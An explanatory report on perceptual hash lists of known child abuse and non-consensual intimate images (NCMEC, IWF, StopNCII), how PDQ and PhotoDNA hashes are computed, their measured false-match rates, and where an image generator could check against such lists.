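# Perceptual hash matching of known intimate-abuse images as a filter for image generators

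## Hash lists of abusive images and where an image generator could use them

Perceptual hash matching is a technique for recognising copies of a known picture without storing the picture itself. Software reduces an image to a short string of characters, called a hash or digital fingerprint, and compares it with a list of hashes from images already identified as abusive. Social networks and other online services use such lists to stop people from reposting sexual images of children, or of adults who did not consent. In principle, the same lists could also filter an image generator, an AI program that makes a picture from a written description or another picture. However, the lists only contain hashes of existing images, and most sexual deepfakes (synthetic sexual pictures of real people) are new. A list's usefulness therefore depends on which images people add to it and the stage at which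 the generator's operator checks images against it.

### Terms

Non-consensual intimate images (NCII) are sexual or nude images, real or synthetic, made or shared without the consent of the person shown. Definitions differ on whether an image must be shared to count. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues, 2025), an interview study with 13 victim-survivors, defines NCII to include creating, distributing and threatening to distribute such content, as well as sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) and sexual deepfakes. The *FAQ* of StopNCII.org, a service for adults who fear that someone will post their intimate images, defines NCII as the act of sharing such images, including manipulated ones. The difference matters little for a social network but a lot for an image generator, because someone could use the generator to make a fake nude of a colleague and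 never show it to anybody. That image would be NCII under the study's definition but not under StopNCII.org's.

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of people under 18, whether or not they consented. The law in most of the world treats it very differently from sexual imagery of adults, so StopNCII refers anyone who was under 18 in the picture to a separate service.

A cryptographic hash changes completely if one bit of the file changes, so it finds only exact copies. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed, explains in *Our Methodology and Data Standards* that a picture with one altered pixel counts as a different image with its own hash. A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone resizes, compresses or slightly edits the image, so software can find altered copies by looking for similar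 hashes. A hash list is a database of hashes of known abusive images, which the organization that maintains it can share with many companies without sharing the images themselves.

### Lists that analysts check

The largest of the lists described here belongs to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the nonprofit to which US companies must report CSAM when they become aware of it. Such a list is useful because many of the same images are reported repeatedly. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, companies submitted 29.4 million images in 2025, of which only 13.9 million were unique. Imagery of one child has circulated for 20 years and has appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times.

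NCMEC's analysts review an image or video at least three times to confirm that it is CSAM before adding its hash to the list. Technology companies also contribute hashes, including Google, which reports its contributions in its *Transparency Report*. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. Companies use the list voluntarily, and 78 is a small number compared with the just over 300 that filed a report with NCMEC that year.

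The IWF keeps a smaller list and describes in more detail how it is made. Fourteen assessors look at each image, grade its severity under the UK's sentencing guidelines and record details such as the child's apparent age before the software creates a hash. A quality assurance team of five, which answers to a different director, checks their work. According to IWF's *All-time hash data*, the list held 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025, including 317,101 added that year. About 3.05 million of the total came from images and the rest from videos. Fifty-four IWF members subscribed to the list, and a newer product, Image Intercept, offers matching to non-members, as IWF's *Hashing Insights* explains. The totals count files rather than scenes, so five slightly different versions of the same photograph can add five entries to a list of exact hashes.

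The IWF also exchanges hashes with the Child Abuse Image Database, a national store of material that UK police forces have collected. In 2025 IWF staff assessed more than 600,000 files from the database. A significant proportion did not qualify for the hash list, because the image fell short of the criminal threshold or the assessors could not be completely confident that it showed a child. This suggests that even files from police investigations need human checking before their hashes are used for automatic blocking.

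### Lists that the people pictured fill themselves

NCMEC also runs Take It Down, for people who believe someone may share an explicit image of them from when they were under 18. (It is separate from the Take It Down Act, a US law on removing NCII.) The person submits an image or video, the service computes a hash, and NCMEC passes the hash to participating platforms, which use it voluntarily. NCMEC's *2025 Impact Report* counts more than 130,000 submissions and more than 273,000 new hashes for the year. NCMEC describes no review of these images comparable to the three checks a file gets before it enters the main CSAM list.

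StopNCII does the same job for adults. SWGfL, a British charity that also runs the Revenge Porn Helpline, developed it with Meta and operates it. According to the service's home page, *Stop Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*, people can use the service only for images that show them nude, semi-nude or engaged in a sexual act. They must have been 18 or older when the image was taken, be over 18 now and still have the file. A friend or a lawyer can't submit on someone's behalf.

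Deepfakes qualify on the same conditions, two of which matter a great deal for image generators. The person pictured must have a copy of the fake, so it must already exist and they must know about it. The image must also be intimate, so people can't add an ordinary holiday or profile photo to the list, even if they fear that someone will turn it into a nude.

The StopNCII.org list grew from one million hashes at the service's third anniversary (SWGfL, *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect Over 1,000,000 Images Online*) to two million a year later, covering over 785,000 cases (UK Safer Internet Centre, 2025, *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online*). Its partners include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Bumble (SWGfL, *StopNCII*), and Bluesky joined in 2025. Google announced that its search engine would begin using the hashes within a few months (Hunt, 2025, *Developing a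 new partnership to combat non-consensual intimate imagery on Search*).

Nobody at StopNCII ever sees the pictures, which is the main difference between its list and the CSAM lists of NCMEC and the IWF. *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), by the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, provides standard terms for this difference. A hash is verified if somebody had determined that its source image was abusive by the time the hash entered the database, and unverified otherwise. Ofcom wrote the definition for intimate images of adults, but it also applies easily to CSAM. The lists from NCMEC and IWF analysts hold verified hashes, while StopNCII's hashes are unverified.

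If SWGfL had asked people to send in their photographs for checking, they would have had to show a stranger the picture they want to keep from strangers, and presumably far fewer would have come forward. The drawback of the private design is that someone could submit a film poster or a photograph of a politician, and nobody at StopNCII could notice. If a platform later finds a copy of that poster, the software has matched correctly and the mistake is in the list. This differs from a false match, in which the software treats two different images as the same one. Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* therefore advises platforms that rely on unverified hashes to have people review a larger share of the matches.

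### A StopNCII case from start to finish

Suppose a man threatens to post a nude photograph of his former girlfriend. She is 30, took the picture herself last year, and still has it on her phone. *How StopNCII.org Works* describes what happens next in six steps, and the FAQ gives the technical details.

She opens the StopNCII website and selects the photograph. Her phone computes the hash using PDQ or PhotoDNA, which are both perceptual hash algorithms. For a video it would use MD5, a cryptographic hash algorithm, so only an exact copy of the file would match. The phone sends the hash but not the photograph, which she can delete afterwards. She receives a case number to go with her PIN. If she loses either, StopNCII can't recover it, because it doesn't ask for her name or require her email address.

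StopNCII stores the hash in its bank and sends it to the partner companies, including any that join later. Each partner compares the images that users upload with the hashes from the bank. When the man uploads the photograph to one of these platforms, the hashes match, and the platform reviews the photograph and removes it if it breaks the platform's own policy on intimate images. One answer in the *FAQ* omits the review and states that platforms remove every match, but according to the other answers and SWGfL, platforms review matches first. Because the hashes are unverified, a review seems necessary, at least the first time a given hash produces a match.

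The woman can check her case to see whether a platform has blocked the picture, though updates may take three to five days. She can also withdraw the case, but partners that already know of the hash reserve the right to keep enforcing their policies.

StopNCII acknowledges that its protection has gaps. If someone crops a hashed photograph or puts a filter over it, the match may fail. The victim would then have to hash the altered version separately, which requires having a copy of it. The service doesn't cover encrypted messages or websites that haven't joined.

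### Where a generator could consult a list

Developers train an image generator on a very large collection of captioned images, much of it from the web. In a diffusion model, a common design, the training program adds random noise to an image and has a neural network estimate that noise from the noisy image and its caption. The program then adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, to reduce the error slightly, and repeats this many times across the collection. The finished model consists of those weights and contains no image files. To make an image from a text prompt, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by the prompt, until a picture is left. If the user uploads a photo, the model can start from a partly noised version of it, or keep most of it and fill in one region. A nudification tool, software that turns an ordinary photo of a person into a fake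 nude or sexual image, can use this fill-in method to replace the clothes.

NCMEC, the IWF and SWGfL built their lists to stop existing images from being shared again. SWGfL's *Preventing and Responding to Intimate Image Abuse*, from September 2026, still describes the aim as "preventing known imagery from being redistributed". Using a list on an image generator is a new purpose, which the IWF has begun to promote. Its *Generative AI Model Providers* offers AI companies the IWF list for keeping known CSAM out of their training data and for blocking it when users upload it, but not for checking the images that a model produces.

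In a training-data check, the developer compares every image in the collection with the list and discards the matches before training starts. No user is waiting for a result, and discarding a few innocent pictures by mistake does little harm. But the check finds only images that are already on the list. If an analyst or a victim adds one of the training images a month after training, the model has already learned from it. The check also doesn't cover further training that people do on their own. IWF warns that offenders use LoRAs (low-rank adaptations, small add-ons that adapt a finished model to a particular subject) to produce realistic abuse images based on real images of a child.

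An upload check screens the photo that a user gives the generator before the model processes it. It addresses a form of abuse that NCMEC reports, in which offenders use AI to make new material from existing abuse imagery of known victims. It is much less useful against nudification, because the starting photo usually shows a clothed person and StopNCII doesn't accept such photos. Unverified hashes also pose a practical difficulty, because a person needs to review any match, and the reviewer would be looking at an image that a user gave to a program in private rather than at a post on a social network.

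With an output check, the operator compares the finished picture with the list before the user sees it. The picture has to be very close to a listed image to match. That could happen if the model reproduces an image from its training data nearly unchanged, which is called memorisation, or if the user uploads a listed image and asks for only a small edit.

The last point where the lists can be used is when someone posts the generated picture on a social network, which checks it like any other upload. The lists' keepers intended them for this use, and Ofcom (2026) had it in mind when it told online platforms to have hash matching, or something equally effective, in place by 30 September. A deepfake can be on StopNCII's list before it is uploaded if the person it depicts has already learned of it, obtained a copy and submitted the hash.

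## How a perceptual hash is computed and compared

StopNCII's website hashes photographs with PDQ or PhotoDNA. PDQ is easier to explain because Facebook (now Meta) published its code. According to Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), the company's engineers took much of their inspiration from pHash, an older algorithm, but wrote PDQ from scratch.

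### From a photograph to 256 bits

Twenning, Baier and Göbel (2023) summarise Meta's technical paper on the PDQ algorithm in *Using Perceptual Hashing for Targeted Content Scanning*. PDQ first converts the picture to greyscale by taking a weighted sum of the red, green and blue in each pixel. Green has the largest weight and blue the smallest, roughly matching how bright each colour looks to the human eye. The later steps use only the greyscale picture, so a copy with a slightly different tint gets nearly the same hash.

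The software then blurs the picture and shrinks it to a square of 64 by 64 pixels, whatever its original shape. Every pixel of the original contributes to the result. If the original measured 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, each pixel of the small version represents a block of about 16 by 16. This removes most of the difference between large and small copies, or between a sharp copy and one saved at lower quality.

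The third step is a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the small picture as a sum of wave patterns. Some of these patterns are broad bands of light and dark, and others are fine stripes. The transform gives each pattern a number, called a coefficient, for how strongly it is present in the picture. Apart from a constant factor, the coefficient is

c(u, v) = Σ a(x, y) · cos(πu(2x + 1)/128) · cos(πv(2y + 1)/128)

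where a(x, y) is the brightness of the pixel in column x and row y, and the sum runs over all 4,096 pixels. The numbers u and v count how many half-waves fit across the picture and down it. PDQ keeps a block of 16 by 16 coefficients with low u and v, which describe the broad layout, and throws away the rest, which describe fine detail.

Finally, PDQ finds the median of these 256 coefficients. It writes a 1 for each coefficient above the median and a 0 for each of the others. The resulting 256 bits are the hash, which programs usually store as 64 hexadecimal characters.

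This procedure works badly on a picture with little detail. In a photograph of a white wall, all the coefficients are close to zero, and slight camera noise determines which ones exceed the median. PDQ therefore also calculates a quality score from the contrast between neighbouring pixels, and software that uses PDQ typically discards hashes with a score below 50. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) explains that the score flags relatively featureless images, which are more likely to match something by accident.

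These steps do not identify what the picture shows. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, but very similar photographs of two different hamburgers may. Likewise, if a woman adds one nude photograph to StopNCII's list, its hash offers no protection against a different nude photograph of her or a deepfake of her in a new pose. A photograph of a stranger in the same position against a similar background could in principle match.

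### PhotoDNA and NeuralHash

Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA in 2009, and Microsoft has never published the full algorithm. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, reconstructed a likely version from the available information. In this version, the software converts the picture to greyscale, shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels, and divides it into 36 overlapping squares of 6 by 6. In each square it measures how sharply the brightness rises and falls, horizontally and vertically, and records four numbers between 0 and 255. The resulting 144 numbers take 8 bits each, which explains why studies describe PhotoDNA as a 1,152-bit hash.

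In March 2026, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel published the first mathematical description of a function whose outputs were identical to PhotoDNA's on a large set of test images (*White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*).

Apple announced NeuralHash in 2021 as part of a plan to look for known CSAM among photos that users store in iCloud, but later withdrew the plan. According to Twenning and colleagues, the software resizes a picture to 360 by 360 pixels and passes it through a neural network. Apple trained the network to give similar outputs for pictures that look alike, not to recognise CSAM. A final step compresses the output to 96 bits.

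Hashes from different algorithms can't be compared, so whoever sets up a list has to commit to an algorithm early. Ofcom notes that nobody knows how to convert a list from one hash function to another, and that an organisation that switched would probably have to rebuild its list from scratch. This would be especially difficult for StopNCII because it never receives the photographs. It would have to ask each person to hash theirs again, and some will have deleted them.

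### Measuring how far apart two hashes are

Software compares two PDQ hashes by counting the positions at which they differ, a count called the Hamming distance. Suppose hashes had only 8 bits, a listed image had the hash 10110010, and a user uploaded a picture with the hash 10010011. The two differ at the third and eighth positions, so their distance is 2. Another picture, with the hash 01110100, differs from the listed one at four positions, which is the average for two random 8-bit strings.

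The match threshold is the largest distance that still counts as a match. With a threshold of 2, the first upload matches and the second doesn't. But 8 bits are far too few for real use. Of the 256 possible hashes, 37 lie within a distance of 2 of any given hash, so an unrelated picture would have about a 14% chance of matching.

PDQ's documentation recommends treating two hashes as a match if they differ in 31 or fewer of their 256 bits. Researchers often divide the number of differing bits by the length of the hash, which turns this threshold into about 0.12. In practice the threshold works as 30, because the comparison with the median gives nearly every PDQ hash equal numbers of ones and zeros, and two such hashes always differ in an even number of bits.

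PhotoDNA hashes consist of numbers rather than single bits, so researchers usually compare them with the L2 distance, also called Euclidean distance:

L2(x, y) = √( (x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x₁₄₄ − y₁₄₄)² )

For two toy hashes, (10, 200, 35) and (13, 196, 35), the differences are 3, 4 and 0, so the Euclidean (L2) distance is √(9 + 16) = 5. By this measure, two full PhotoDNA hashes could be at most 3,060 apart. Microsoft has not disclosed which distance measure or threshold it uses. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* cites earlier research that recommended an L2 threshold between 150 and 175.

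Sources disagree on whether Apple's system would have tolerated any difference between hashes. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) reports that the original design looked only for identical NeuralHashes, while Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel read Apple's documents as also allowing near-matches.

### What pure chance predicts, and why photographs do worse

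Imagine an ideal 256-bit hash, in which each bit of an unrelated picture is an independent coin toss. Two unrelated hashes would then differ in 128 places on average. The chance that they differ in 31 or fewer is the number of hashes within that distance, divided by the number of all possible hashes:

P = ( C(256, 0) + C(256, 1) + … + C(256, 31) ) / 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 2⁻¹²³

C(256, k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits differ. The result is about one in 10³⁷. If that were the real figure, a service could compare every photograph ever taken with every hash on every list and still expect no false matches.

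PDQ seems at first to come close to this ideal. In *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2022) compared each of a million Flickr photographs with 50 others chosen at random, or about 50 million pairs. The average distance was exactly half the bits. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the distances spread around the average, was 0.0321 of the hash length, close to the 0.03125 that coin tosses would give.

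However, the average and the spread mostly describe ordinary pairs, and a threshold of 31 lies about 12 standard deviations below the average. The false-match rate depends on how often pairs fall that far below it. With ideal hashes, the closest of 50 million pairs should differ in roughly 84 bits, but the closest pair in the study differed in only 10. McKeown and Buchanan had removed only exact duplicate files, so that pair may well have been two versions of the same photograph. Even so, the example shows why inferring the false-match rate from the shape of the middle of the distribution would be a mistake.

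The coin-toss model fails because photographs resemble each other. Landscapes tend to be bright at the top and darker at the bottom, and portraits have a face in the middle. A bit that records such a pattern usually has the same value across pictures of that kind. Bits can also be correlated, so knowing one helps to predict another. Both effects make two unrelated pictures agree more often than coin tosses would.

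Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured both effects in NeuralHash by hashing 30,000 images of each of several types. In pictures without people, every bit was a 1 between 35% and 65% of the time, as it should be, but in celebrity portraits, 30 of the 96 bits fell outside that range. The bits were also more correlated in the portraits. Independent bits should agree about half the time, but 14% of the pairs of bits in the portraits agreed less than 40% or more than 60% of the time, compared with 0.22% in the pictures without people.

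If the bits were biased but still independent, the chance that two hashes are identical would be the product of the chances that they agree on each of the 96 bits. If a bit equals 1 with probability p, two pictures agree on it with probability p² + (1 − p)², the chance that both have a 1 or both have a 0. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel calculated from the measured biases that someone would need to hash about 2⁴³·⁵ portraits, or 12 trillion, before two different ones shared a hash. In practice, two did after about 70,000. Bias alone can't explain such a large gap, so most of it presumably comes from correlated bits.

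They therefore asked how many bits an ideal hash would need to produce as many false matches as they had observed. On the portraits, 96-bit NeuralHash behaved like an ideal hash of about 31 bits. The 1,152-bit PhotoDNA behaved like one of about 34 bits at an L2 threshold of 150 and 29 bits at a threshold of 175. These figures may be too low for more varied pictures, since the portraits were mostly frontal shots of celebrities and the pictures without people produced no false matches. But many intimate images show faces, and people often ask image generators for portraits.

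To remove duplicates from *MONET* (2026), a dataset for training image generators, its developers used pHash, PDQ's 64-bit ancestor. They found groups of unrelated pictures whose hashes differed by only one bit because the pictures had similar overall layouts. PDQ keeps four times as many coefficients, so it should confuse fewer such pictures, but it starts from the same kind of coarse information.

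### Counting false matches across a whole list

A generator's operator doesn't compare one picture with one hash. Each picture goes up against the entire list, so the number of comparisons quickly becomes enormous:

expected false matches = images checked × hashes on the list × chance of a false match per comparison

Checking a million pictures against the IWF's list of about 3.2 million hashes takes 3.2 trillion comparisons. To expect fewer than one false match, the operator needs the chance of a false match per comparison to be below one in 3.2 trillion. An ideal hash with exact matching would need about 42 bits to achieve this. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that PhotoDNA, on portraits, is equivalent to an ideal hash of 29 to 34 bits.

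The formula also shows that false matches can increase without any change to a system's software. When StopNCII's list doubled, partners that kept the same threshold could expect about twice as many false matches for the same number of uploads.

The chance of a false match per comparison has to be an average over the kinds of pictures the service handles. A figure measured on holiday landscapes would be of little use to a generator that mostly makes portraits. The formula doesn't require the comparisons to be independent, but if they aren't, false matches can cluster. For example, one picture in a very common pose might match ten hashes while thousands of other pictures match none, so the operator would count ten false matches but have only one picture to review.

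Sources don't always specify whether a published error rate is for one comparison or for one picture checked against a whole list. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel quote a 2023 European Commission report that put PhotoDNA's false positives at "no more than 1 in 50 billion", based on testing. If that meant one in 50 billion pictures, false matches would be extremely rare, but if it meant one in 50 billion comparisons, a list of 3.2 million hashes would produce a false match for roughly every 15,500 pictures. The estimate goes back to Hany Farid, who developed PhotoDNA with Microsoft. According to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, his 2019 report doesn't explain how it was reached.

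### Choosing a threshold for each check

Researchers measure the quality of a matching system by its precision, the share of its matches that are correct, and its recall, the share of the copies present that it finds. Suppose an operator checks a million pictures, of which 100 are copies of listed images, and the software flags 90 of the copies and 10 other pictures. Precision and recall are both 90%.

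If the next million pictures contain only 10 copies, and the software finds 9 of them and again flags 10 unrelated pictures, recall is still 90%, but precision drops to 47% because there are fewer copies to find. A threshold that works well on a social network where people often repost abusive images may therefore give mostly false alarms in a generator that seldom encounters them.

A looser threshold finds more altered copies but also lets in more false matches. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing* used an unusually loose one. It plotted how often harmless pictures triggered a match at each threshold and chose the point where the curve began to rise. For PDQ this was a distance of 0.325, or about 83 bits, at which 1% of harmless pictures matched. That rate may be tolerable in an experiment, but a service with ten million uploads a day would get 100,000 false alarms daily.

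*Dataset Collections* (2026), a study of duplicates in medical image datasets, instead set a strict threshold so that the duplicates it found would be reliable, accepting that it would miss others. The study checked 1,000 pairs of images that the software had flagged and 4,000 that it hadn't. The unflagged pairs were needed because checking only flagged pairs can reveal false matches but not missed copies. The study concluded that precision was good and recall limited.

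A loose threshold makes sense for checking training data, because wrongly discarding a picture does little harm, while a missed copy goes into the model. *MONET* removed about 21.6 million images with pHash despite its known confusions, although it was looking for duplicates rather than abuse. But false matches fall most heavily on pictures that resemble listed ones, so a very loose threshold could remove a disproportionate number of ordinary portraits. The developer should also apply a stricter standard before reporting anything to the authorities than before discarding a file.

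An output check can also be fairly loose if its only consequence is withholding the picture. The user can ask again, and because generation starts from random noise, the next picture will usually look different. Punishing the user for a match at this stage would be much harder to justify, because they may not have known that their prompt would produce a copy of anything.

The upload check is the most difficult, because the user chose the picture and a match looks like evidence of a crime. Steinebach warns that false positives can lead to wrongful accusations with serious legal consequences. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel point out that even a successful appeal can take considerable time, during which the user may be locked out of their account and its data. But if the operator sets a very strict threshold to avoid false positives, someone who has slightly altered an abusive photograph can use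 the generator to make more material from it.

The operator could use two thresholds. It would refuse any upload within the looser one, but without automatically banning or reporting the user. Only a much closer match would go to a human reviewer, who would decide whether to do either. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) likewise considers human verification important in high-stakes uses of perceptual hashing. Review is expensive, though, and it can correct only false matches. As Twenning and colleagues note, reviewers never see the copies that the software fails to flag.

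Review also works better for CSAM than for intimate images of adults. If a picture of a beach matches a CSAM hash by accident, the reviewer can see at once that the match is false. But if a couple's consensual nude photograph falsely matches a StopNCII hash, the reviewer sees a nude adult, as in a correct match, and has no original to compare it with. Ofcom acknowledges that verifying a match without the original files may be difficult or impossible. The reviewer could check how close the two hashes are, since a distance of 2 bits is more convincing than one of 30, but the picture itself may offer no further clue. For StopNCII hashes, the operator therefore has good reason to do no more than refuse the request unless the match is extremely close.

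Apple planned a different safeguard, which would have allowed human review only after an account had accumulated a certain number of matches. Apple engineers put that number at around 30, according to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel. A threshold makes sense for a photo library, where a collector of CSAM may store hundreds of known images and an innocent person is very unlikely to have 30 false matches. It would be less useful for an image generator, where someone can do a great deal of harm with a single uploaded photograph.

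## Laboratory tests of false matches between different images

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) puts PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than one in 50 billion and, like the Commission's 2023 report, attributes the figure to testing. If this is the chance of wrongly flagging a picture, a generator that makes ten million pictures a day could produce about one false match every 14 years.

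### Where "one in 50 billion" came from

The false-match rate of one in 50 billion began as a design target. In 2008 Microsoft, NCMEC and Hany Farid agreed on requirements for a tool to find CSAM. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel quote them from an article Farid published ten years later. The tool had to analyse a picture in under two milliseconds, recognise at least 99% of the pictures it was looking for, and wrongly flag no more than one picture in 50 billion. It was also not allowed to extract or share any identifiable content.

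According to iTnews' *Facebook deploys PhotoDNA to scan for child abuse material*, Farid gave a different false-positive rate when Facebook adopted PhotoDNA in 2011, between one in two billion and one in ten billion. He noted that the software had not wrongly flagged any of the two billion MSN images it had scanned. ICMEC, an international organisation for missing and exploited children, also uses the figure of one in ten billion.

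Two billion scans without an error can't establish a rate that low. If something never happens in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3/n, or one in 670 million here. The lists were also tiny by today's standards, which made accidental matches less likely. Microsoft was using 4,000 NCMEC hashes on its SkyDrive storage service and 10,000 on its search engine, Bing.

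Farid (2019) repeated the original number in *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that PhotoDNA had an "expected error rate of approximately 1 in 50 billion". His testimony is the only source the European Commission cites for its claim about testing, but it doesn't describe a test.

Farid later cast doubt on the target. In *Digital Crime Scenes* (2021), a SafeToNet Foundation podcast interview, the host read out the 2008 requirements and remarked that they had been set up to fail. Farid agreed and said that meeting even one of them was beyond the technology of 2008, and still was in 2021. This was a spoken aside and shouldn't be given too much weight, but it is hard to reconcile with his testimony two years earlier.

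Checking the 2008 target directly would take about 150 billion pictures without a false match. Microsoft told the Commission that it processed 11.7 billion items worldwide in 2023 and 9.6 billion in 2024, so at that pace, processing 150 billion would take it about 14 years. Researchers can make billions of comparisons with far fewer pictures by comparing every picture in a collection with every other, because 200,000 pictures make 20 billion pairs. However, this measures the false-match rate per comparison, whereas the 2008 target was worded as a rate per picture.

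### Steinebach's test on cheerleaders and everyday photographs

Before running his own tests, Steinebach had seen an even stronger claim, which he attributes to an NCMEC study, that PhotoDNA's false-positive rate was below one in a trillion. He suspected that the figure mixed measurements with mathematical assumptions.

The first test used 2,000 photographs of a group of cheerleaders in similar poses and compared every pair, about two million in all. No two photographs had hashes within an L2 distance of 200 of each other. At a threshold of 225, 0.3% of the photographs had a false match, and at 500 about 19% did.

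In a larger test, Steinebach drew 600 photographs at random from a set of 160,000 everyday scenes and compared each with every other photograph in the set, making about 96 million comparisons. The closest pair, at a distance of 50, was a correct match between colour and black-and-white versions of the same photograph. The next closest, at 221, looked like two shots from the same series. The next closest after that were photographs of giraffes in one scene, with their heads in different positions.

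Steinebach concluded that a threshold between 150 and 175 was a good compromise between false matches and missed copies. But he called his experiments minimal compared with practical use, where a service might check billions of pictures a day against a larger list, and warned that operators might need a stricter threshold. His caution was justified, because finding no false match in 96 million comparisons rules out only rates above about one in 32 million. At that rate, a list of two million hashes would produce a false match for about 6% of the pictures checked.

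He also found a reason to expect false matches at larger scale. If the 144 numbers in a PhotoDNA hash were spread evenly over their range, they would average 127.5. Across the 160,000 photographs the average was only 64, and numbers from the middle of the picture tended to be higher than those from the edges. Hashes concentrated in part of the range are more likely to be close together by chance.

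### 20 billion pairs of celebrity faces

In a 2026 USENIX Security study, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel made about 200 times as many comparisons. They hashed 202,599 pictures from CelebA, a research collection of celebrity faces, and compared all 20.5 billion possible pairs. They chose faces because CSAM often contains them and because people keep many pictures of faces on their phones. For contrast, they repeated the test with photographs without people.

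The researchers ran PhotoDNA from leaked code. After discussions with Microsoft, they confirmed that their results are accurate for the version currently in use. They took Apple's NeuralHash from an iPhone.

When two hashes matched, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel judged whether the pictures looked the same to a person. They counted unclear cases as correct matches, which would tend to make their count of false matches too low. They identified at least 4,629 pictures that were duplicates of others or looked very similar to them, and used these to estimate how many matches each algorithm missed.

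| Algorithm and pictures | False matches | Similar pictures missed | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA, threshold 150, clear faces | 1 | 24.1% | 34.2 bits |
| PhotoDNA, threshold 175, clear faces | 32 | 17.8% | 29.2 bits |
| NeuralHash, clear faces | 12 | 64.7% | 30.7 bits |
| NeuralHash, blur on the face only | 6 | 77.3% | 31.9 bits |
| NeuralHash, medium blur | 126 | 57.9% | 27.2 bits |
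| NeuralHash, heavy blur | 270 | 47.3% | 26.0 bits |

The photographs without people produced no false matches with either algorithm.

A hash's effective length is the length of an ideal hash that would produce as many false matches. PhotoDNA's can be checked by hand. Excluding the 4,629 similar pictures leaves 197,970, which make 19.6 billion pairs. One false match in 19.6 billion pairs is about one in 2³⁴·², which gives an effective length of 34.2 bits. At a threshold of 175, there were 32 false matches, or one in 612 million pairs. This is about one in 2²⁹·², or 29.2 bits.

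The single false match at a threshold of 150 had a distance of 144, well inside the range where Steinebach found none. The two results are consistent because Steinebach made 96 million comparisons, which would have had about a 0.5% chance of producing a false match at a rate of one in 19.6 billion, and only about a 15% chance even at the rate found for a threshold of 175.

NeuralHash missed many more of the similar pictures, largely because Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel counted only identical hashes as matches. Accepting near-matches would have found more of these pictures but also produced more false matches. Blurring the whole picture made different faces much harder to tell apart, presumably because it removes the details that distinguish them and leaves the layout they share. Among the heavily blurred pictures, two hashes were each shared by five different images. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel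 report that even slight blurring also increases PhotoDNA's false matches.

Apple reproduced all of the NeuralHash results, acknowledged the problems and said it was looking into solutions. It had already changed the NeuralHash files on Macs around the end of 2023, without explanation. The newer version produced 12 false matches on clear faces and more than 1,000 on heavily blurred ones. The PhotoDNA results matter more for the abuse lists discussed here, because StopNCII doesn't use NeuralHash.

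### How far the face results apply

The figures for missed pictures include more than missed copies, because Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel counted two separate photographs of someone in a very close pose as similar, along with duplicates and pictures with a different filter. A hash arguably should distinguish two separate photographs. They don't report how many of the 4,629 pictures were of this kind, so their results can't be used to calculate the miss rate for real copies. That rate is probably much lower than 24%, since Steinebach found about 99% of compressed or resized copies at the same thresholds.

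The effective length of 34.2 bits also rests on a single false match. Its 95% confidence range runs from about 32 to 39 bits, and the upper end corresponds to roughly 220 times fewer false matches than the lower end. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel acknowledge that with one match they can't meaningfully compare their model with what they observed. The estimate of 29.2 bits at a threshold of 175 is much more precise, with a range of about 28.7 to 29.7. At that threshold, the model's predictions also agreed closely with the observed counts.

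The paper's false-positive rate is the share of pictures in a collection that are involved in a false match. At a threshold of 150, that is 2 out of 202,599 pictures, or 0.001%, and at 175 it is 64, or 0.03%. This share increases with the size of the collection because each picture is compared with more others. For 100 million faces, the predicted rate is 0.51% at a threshold of 150 and 16.1% at 175, although the chance of a false match per comparison is unchanged.

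They then compare these percentages with one in 50 billion and conclude that PhotoDNA misses its target by many orders of magnitude. That is fair if the target is a rate per picture, as its wording suggests, and the list is large. But if it is a rate per comparison, their 19.6 billion pairs should have produced about 0.4 false matches. They found one at a threshold of 150, which is compatible with the claim, and 32 at a threshold of 175, which is about 80 times the expected number. So the official figure could be roughly right or badly wrong, depending on the unit, which the European Commission doesn't specify, and the threshold, which Microsoft doesn't disclose. Without those details, the figure is of little use for predicting how many false matches a generator would have.

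The choice of pictures probably matters even more. CelebA consists mostly of frontal faces, more than 70% of them white, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel concede that real CSAM may produce somewhat fewer errors. The eyes, mouth and hairline fall in much the same place in every close portrait, whereas in a full-length nude the face may take up only a small part of the frame, and the pose, furniture and camera angle vary. The cheerleader pictures are the closest either study comes to a set of posed bodies, but two million pairs are far too few to measure a false-match rate this low.

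Microsoft's early experience also suggests that ordinary pictures cause fewer false matches than portraits. If it compared all two billion MSN images with at least 4,000 hashes, it made at least eight trillion comparisons. At 34.2 effective bits, eight trillion comparisons should have produced about 400 false matches, but Farid reported none. This is weak evidence, because Microsoft may have used a stricter threshold and the article doesn't explain how anyone checked the matches, but it is consistent with the absence of false matches among the photographs without people.

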